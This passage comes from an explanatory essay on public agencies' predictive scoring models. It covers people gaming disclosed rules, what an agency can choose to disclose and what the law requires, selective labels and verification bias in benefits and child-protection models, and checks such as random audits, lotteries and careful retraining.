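Equal weights are best once people respond. Cutting the first weight by a third makes people inflate the measure less, and each unit they add also counts for less. Dropping the measure would be worse than leaving the weights alone, because the measure still contains useful information. As with the poverty scores, the damage comes from differences in people's ability to game the measure. If everybody inflated it equally, the agency could keep the original weights.

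The Kenyan rules for estimating income followed this pattern. The resistant rule gave outgoing texts, which are easy to change, about 73% less weight than the standard rule did, but gave outgoing calls only 13% less.

### How far this carries over to welfare

In Kenya, secrecy worked well over a single week. When the standard rule was hidden, its error was only about 3% higher than in weeks with no reward. People tried to guess which behaviour the app rewarded but often guessed wrong. Only 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction when the rule was hidden, compared with 75% when people could see it.

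But people in the study had little chance to learn a hidden rule. The researchers made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later got the hidden version. The man with 30 SIM cards, by contrast, had months to learn. A welfare rule can stay in use for years, and advisers can pool what their clients tell them.

The resistant rule also did slightly better in the experiment when it was hidden, despite the worry that hiding such a rule makes it less accurate. This doesn't contradict Ghalme and colleagues' theorem, because payments in Kenya rose gradually. A person who guessed slightly wrong lost only a few shillings, whereas a household that misses a benefit cutoff by one point loses the whole benefit.

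Several other differences make the 23% a poor forecast for a benefits agency. The Kenyans could earn at most $10 a week and did nothing wrong by sending extra texts. A benefit can be worth far more, which should encourage gaming, but lying to get one can be a crime. The Kenyans also used the app directly, without a caseworker. The predictions were weak to begin with, as phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in people's incomes.

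A benefits agency would struggle to estimate the cost of gaming in the same way, because it would have to pay people to lie on their forms. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to predict how much others would change each behaviour. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations with open rules, a resistant rule built on these guesses predicted income clearly better than the standard rule, though not quite as well as one built on the measured costs. It predicted intelligence no better than the standard rule did. An agency could start with its caseworkers' guesses, but it should check them against inspection results.

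### Reasons, inputs or weights

An agency doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| What the agency discloses | What an honest claimant can do | What somebody gaming the score learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a decision | Correct a wrong fact and ask for a review | One clue for each refusal |
| The list of inputs | Check the relevant records before applying | Which answers to change, but not by how much |
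| The weights and the cutoff | Work out the result and check the agency's calculation | The cheapest change that will succeed |

Listing the inputs is enough to cause some concealment. Indonesians under-reported televisions after seeing a question about them, even though they didn't know the formula. Knowing the whole rule lets people aim for a particular score, as the pile-ups in Colombia and Italy showed. Giving applicants the reasons for their own decision is the safest form of disclosure when somebody applies once, but a gang that applies a hundred times can combine the reasons to work out more of the rule. An agency could give everybody full reasons and limit how quickly people can reapply.

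An agency could also decide separately for each input whether to disclose it. Revealing that a score uses wages reported by employers carries little risk, because a claimant can't easily change them. The case for secrecy is strongest for unverified answers, which also deserve less weight in the score.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. This right clearly applies when a decision is fully automated. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it ruled that people must get an intelligible account of how their data led to the result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages,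 adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if a person made the decision.

Britain kept the EU's data protection rules when it left, then amended them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the amended rules, an organisation that makes a significant decision entirely by machine must tell the person about it and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The Department for Work and Pensions maintains that its advances model makes no automated decisions, because a caseworker decides every case it flags. If that is right, these safeguards don't apply to the model.

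These laws mostly require agencies to give reasons, and none clearly obliges them to publish their weights. That is a sensible limit if the main aim is to let people challenge mistakes, though it does little to help outsiders test a model for bias.

### Disclosing the rule in some regions first

An agency could measure the effect of secrecy by randomly assigning regions to different levels of disclosure. Some regions would disclose nothing, some would give reasons, some would also list the inputs, and the rest would publish the whole rule. Varying disclosure between individuals wouldn't work, because people would pass the rule on. The trial should run for at least a year, so that advisers and fraudsters have time to learn, and the agency shouldn't retrain the model in only some of the regions.

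Specialists would then review a random sample of paid claims in each group, without knowing which group a claim came from. The agency would need about 6,700 reviews per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5% in the share of claims paid wrongly, and more if claims in the same region resemble one another.

The agency should review refused claims too. Suppose that for every 10,000 claims, publishing the inputs lets through 50 more false ones but prevents 80 wrongful refusals, because applicants correct their records first. An agency that counted only fraud would miss those 80 and conclude that secrecy had worked.

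## Can a model's accuracy still be measured once it is in use?

Publishing a scoring rule can change what people put on their forms, so a model's accuracy on old forms may no longer hold. Secret models have a similar problem because developers test them on past records, often from other places, in which nobody was responding to the score.

The software company Epic sold American hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers who tested the model in 2021 found 0.63. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a review, adds that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

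A model can also rank people well in a new place and still get the size of the risk wrong. American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a hearing. It was trained on data from 1.5 million cases. Wang and colleagues note that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. A score that meant a 10% risk in the training data might mean 1% there. This error would not affect the AUC, which depends only on the ranking.

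The obvious answer is to measure again after launch. But by then the agency's records depend partly on what it did with the scores.

### Errors that nobody looked for

Suppose a benefits agency reviews every claim that its model flags and only a few of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims reviewed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors found | 50 | 10 |
| Errors as a share of all claims | 5% | 0.1% |
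| Errors as a share of reviewed claims | 5% | 5% |

If the agency counts unreviewed claims as correct, flagged claims appear 50 times as likely as unflagged ones to contain errors, and the flag's AUC is about 0.87. But if the 200 unflagged claims it reviewed were a random sample, about 500 unflagged claims contain errors, and the agency has missed 490 of them. In that case both groups have the same error rate and the true AUC is 0.5, so the flag is no better than choosing 1,000 claims at random.

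Ten errors in 200 claims gives a rough estimate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. Flagged claims could still have twice the usual error rate. The estimate also depends on how staff chose the 200. If they picked claims that looked odd, the error rate among the other 9,800 might be only 1%, and flagged claims would be between four and five times as likely to be wrong as the rest.

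Medical researchers have called this problem verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when doctors give the definitive test only to patients they suspect of having the disease.

Selective labels can also hide unfairness. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of police stops in New York. A model could have equal error rates across groups among the people police had stopped, but clearly unequal rates among all the city's residents.

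A change in whom an agency acts on can look like a change in people's behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that when New York's courts began releasing many more defendants before trial, the average risk among those released rose. Defendants needn't have become more dangerous, since the courts were now also seeing outcomes for people they would once have detained. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that unobserved outcomes can make the link between people's features and their outcomes seem to shift. It proposes a method for testing a model before launch when outcomes are known only for people selected by past decisions and the new population also differs from the old one.

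### Harm that never comes

A good score can produce the same records as the worthless flag. Suppose a child protection agency visits 1,000 high-scoring families and none of the 10,000 others. Without visits, 200 of the high-scoring families would come to harm, but the visits prevent 150 of these cases, leaving 50. Among the other families, 500 come to harm. The recorded rate of harm is 5% in both groups, although without the visits it would have been four times as high among the high-scoring families.

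Reviewing more cases wouldn't help, because the records are correct but don't show what would have happened without the visits. Wang and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. Doctors had tended to put these patients in intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk.

Visiting high-scoring families more often can distort a model's measured accuracy in two ways. Investigators may find more problems in these families because they visit them more, which makes the model look more accurate, and the visits may also prevent harm, which makes it look less accurate. These errors may roughly cancel out, so a steady AUC is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

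### Predicting danger or predicting the agency

Even a complete set of labels may record the wrong thing. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which depends on the decisions of caseworkers and judges as well as on the danger to the child.

Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, wanted to predict the harm a child would suffer if the county did nothing. That would have required records of children the county had left alone, but it had investigated about half of all reports. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, with only 21 suitable cases in about five years. For most reports, the county had no meaningful record of whether investigators had confirmed the maltreatment. The researchers chose removal as the label because it was at least a sign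 that workers had been seriously worried.

About 13% of children in investigated reports went into foster care within two years, compared with 5% of children whose reports the county closed. The gap may show that screeners were good at picking out children in danger. But an investigator who visits a home can also find reasons for removal that nobody would otherwise have seen.

The developers measured the removal model's AUC, about 0.77, only on investigated reports. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the model ranks the reports that screeners would have closed, even though the tool is supposed to help them decide which reports to close.

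An invented example shows how such a model can learn the agency's habits. Two groups each contain 1,000 children, 100 of whom are in danger. The agency knows the first group's families well, and it removes 70 of the endangered children and 50 of the safe ones. In the second group, it removes 40 endangered children and 20 safe ones. A model trained on removals gives the first group a risk of 12% and the second a risk of 6%, although the danger is the same.

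Other labels also have faults. For example, a new report to the hotline can be observed whether or not the county investigated the first one, but Coston and colleagues point out that people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk.

Checking a model's scores against an outcome from a different source can show that the label it was trained on is a poor one. Liu and colleagues describe an American health care model that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. It seemed equally well calibrated for Black and white patients when judged on costs. But Black patients faced more barriers to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. When researchers compared the scores with direct measures of health, they found that the model understated Black patients' needs.

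### What hospital records can confirm

The Allegheny developers made a similar check in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020). They linked the scores of 47,305 children reported between 2010 and 2016 to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital.

| Children with a hospital visit for | Highest-scoring 5% | Lowest-scoring half |
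|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 per 100 | 4.9 per 100 |
| An injury from abuse | 2.0 per 100 | 0.2 per 100 |
| Self-harm or attempted suicide | 1.0 per 100 | 0.1 per 100 |

The scores had no relationship with hospital visits for cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause, so high-scoring children weren't simply more likely to go to hospital for everything. In San Diego, Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* also found no relationship between a child protection score and medical visits unrelated to maltreatment.

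Injuries rise with the Allegheny score, which is good evidence that it predicts more than how caseworkers behave. If it predicted only their behaviour, there would be little reason for this link. But screeners can't use the score to tell which high-scoring child is in danger, since 98 of every 100 children in the top group had no recorded visit for an abuse injury.

The county was also intervening with many of these families, which Moon and colleagues suggest could have confounded the results. Effective help would have made the score look less accurate than it was. The score could have looked more accurate if a caseworker insisted on a medical examination, or if a doctor who knew the family's history was quicker to record abuse.

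The developers' summary says that the score was particularly sensitive to the risk facing white children, and concludes that the system may be protecting them too little. Another possible explanation is that the county was quicker to remove Black children than white children at the same level of danger. A model trained on those removals would then give some Black children high scores that didn't match their injuries.

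The study's main limit as evidence about accuracy in use is its timing. It tested the model on a new outcome, but the reports date from before August 2016, when the county introduced the tool, so the scores had not influenced any screener's decisions.

The Colorado trial comes closer to measuring accuracy in use. The tool was in use in the county at the time, but workers couldn't see the scores of one group of children, so they couldn't have been reacting to them. *Better Together?* finds that higher-scoring children in this group later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Judges also removed more of them from home, and investigators who visited rated them as at higher risk. The pattern held for boys and girls and across the main ethnic and income groups.

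Caseworkers were still reacting to the children, however, and investigated about 30% of them. Because an investigation can lead to treatment for an older problem, Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits only from 30 days after the first report. Even hospital records therefore depend partly on what the agency does. They also leave out children whose parents never take them to a doctor, and neglect that causes harm slowly.

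### Is unaided judgement any easier to test?

Coston and colleagues would first establish whether a model is valid, meaning that it predicts what people think it predicts. They suggest that designers imagine the question they would ask an oracle and compare it with the one they can answer with their data. A hotline screener would ask whether a child will come to harm if the county closes the report, but the data show whether a child went into foster care after the county investigated. A model trained on those data may recommend closing reports about families who did well only because an investigation brought them help.

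Wang and colleagues criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction. They raise seven objections, including selective data and unsuitable labels, and find at least partial evidence for each in all eight systems they examined. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. The argument applies less directly to fraud models, which estimate whether something is already wrong with a claim.

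The usual reply is that human judgement has the same defects. A supervisor who closes a report seldom learns what happened to the child, so people also learn from selectively labelled cases. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Liu and colleagues cite many studies in which statistical predictions were at least as accurate as experts'. But when both are scored against recorded outcomes, faults in the records distort the comparison. If the recorded outcome is removal within two years, a screener who is judging whether the child is safe tonight may look like a poor forecaster while doing the job well.

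The reply is a good reason not to assume that dropping a score will improve an agency's decisions. But the agency should still test the score, which is easier to test than a supervisor. Staff can run two versions of a score on the same thousand cases, while a supervisor who sees a case twice may remember it. A faulty score can also do more damage than a supervisor's errors, because it repeats the same mistake in every office.

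A fair test would compare the model with simpler alternatives. Wang and colleagues describe a formula with two inputs that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, an American court tool that had access to 137 inputs. If a short checklist does as well as a complicated model, staff can calculate the score by hand and see where it goes wrong.

### Checks an agency can run

Random checks are the most direct remedy for selective labels. The agency randomly selects claims from every range of scores, and reviewers examine them all equally thoroughly without knowing the scores. Suppose it checks every high-scoring claim, one in ten of the middle ones and one in a hundred of the low ones. Each error found in the middle range then counts as ten, and each error found in the low range counts as a hundred. This weighting corrects the bias, but the estimate can be imprecise because a single error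 found among the low scores adds a hundred to the total.

Measuring accuracy reliably takes many random checks. To have a good chance of telling a 5% error rate among flagged claims from a 2.5% rate among the rest, the agency in the first example would need about 900 random reviews instead of 200. At two hours each, that is roughly a year's work for one person. America's random tax audits and Britain's random mix of benefit advances show that agencies can collect such samples, but Liu and colleagues say they are rare where resources are short. In child protection, a random check could mean investigating a family for no reason, so a county might instead use hospital records to follow a random sample of closed reports.

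Outcome data from hospitals, employers or schools is useful because the agency doesn't produce it. The Allegheny developers linked their data to hospital records once, but monitoring would mean repeating the link every year or two, which requires legal agreements and careful matching of names. If parents learn that the county reads hospital records, some may avoid the hospital, which would make those records an unreliable measure too.

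An agency can also withhold the score for a small random group of households, and keep doing so after the first trial ends. It can then test whether the score improves decisions, and developers get some records that the score hasn't influenced. The Colorado county lost this comparison when it gave workers the scores for every family after its trial. However, families in the group miss any benefit of the score, and a small group takes a long time to produce useful results. About 2% of children in the Colorado trial went into foster care, so a group of 500 children would have about ten removals, too few to measure the AUC precisely.

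Logging edits and reruns is a much less expensive way to check whether workers' changes make the score more accurate. The software would keep every version of an answer, with the time, the worker and the score it produced. The agency would then take a random sample of edited cases, wait for an independent outcome, and calculate the AUC with the original answers and again with the final ones. If the AUC rises, say from 0.65 to 0.70, the edits probably added information, and if it falls, they probably distorted the data. Workers who know about the log may decide what to enter before they start typing, so a log that shows no edits doesn't prove that nobody adjusted their answers.

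Tests for bunching also require few resources, and an agency can repeat them for each office and each time it moves a cutoff. If it tests 100 honest offices at the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will look suspicious by chance. Bunched scores and long lists of edits help an agency decide where to send its reviewers, but they do not show what was true in any particular case.

### Estimating what would have happened without help

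None of these checks directly measures how much harm the visits prevented. To measure that, the agency needs to know what happens to similar families who are not visited.

Suppose the agency with 1,000 high-scoring families can make only 800 visits and assigns them by lottery. Harm comes to 40 of the 200 families it doesn't visit (20%) and 40 of the 800 it does (5%). The agency now knows that the score was right and that the visits work. A lottery is easiest to defend when there isn't enough help for everyone. Liu and colleagues mention an early use of this method in American unemployment offices, which sent people with a high predicted risk of long unemployment to compulsory services.

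Without a lottery, the comparison can be badly misleading. If workers leave out the 200 families who seem safest, perhaps only 10 of them (5%) come to harm, compared with about 6% of the visited families. These figures might lead someone to conclude that the visits are useless.

Analysts can try to correct for this by comparing visited and unvisited families with similar records. Coston and colleagues explain that this works only if the records include everything that influenced both the visit and the outcome. Records usually don't include, for example, a worker's unease about a voice on the phone. Another method compares families just above a cutoff with those just below it, but it gives little information about families with much higher or lower scores.

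Analysts who can't remove the uncertainty can state it as a range. Suppose they believe that the visited families were two to five times as likely to come to harm as those the workers did not visit. Without visits, 10% to 25% of the visited families would then have come to harm, as would 9% to 21% of all high-scoring families. Even 9% is well above the 5% among low-scoring families, so the score is informative. This conclusion depends on the assumed range, which needs justification.

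Sometimes nobody can observe the missing outcome, even in principle. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment prevents doctors from learning whether they would have recovered. It tests the model against the actual outcome where that is certain, and against experts' guesses where it isn't. A child protection agency could similarly ask a panel to judge what would have happened to families without its help. The panel might share the caseworkers' assumptions, so the agency should report results based on the panel's judgements separately.

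### When retraining repairs a model

Agencies usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on newer records, but whether this helps depends on why the accuracy fell. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from changes that the model causes. The two can look alike on a monitoring chart.

| What changed | Recorded accuracy | Effect of retraining on ordinary records |
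|---|---|---|
| Rents rise, so old income patterns no longer fit | Falls | Repairs the model if the labels are sound |
| Applicants learn which answers to change | Falls if checks uncover the truth, otherwise may not move | Helps until applicants adapt again, and only if checks uncover the truth |
| Visits prevent harm in high-scoring families | Falls | Lowers the scores of families who need visits |
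| Staff look harder at flagged claims | Rises | Teaches the model to flag the same kinds of claim |

In the benefits example, if the agency retrained the model on all 11,000 claims, it would keep flagging the same kinds of claim, as in the earlier example of two districts. If it used the reviewed claims instead, and gave each of the 200 randomly chosen ones a weight of 50, the model would learn that both groups have the same error rate.

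In the child protection example, retraining the model would take visits away from the families who need them. This can be fixed by training the model to predict what happens without a visit, using data from the families who did not get one in the lottery.

Repeated retraining may eventually stop changing the model, as the theorem about performatively stable models predicts, but a stable model can still contain either distortion. The agency should therefore compare the old and new models on its random checks, on outcomes from outside sources, or on families whose scores workers never saw, rather than on its training records.

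It also needs a better trigger for retraining than a drop in measured performance, which is one of the British department's triggers. That rule would detect the rise in rents, but it would also trigger retraining when the visits were working. It would never detect reviewers looking harder at flagged claims, because their extra effort makes the model appear to improve.
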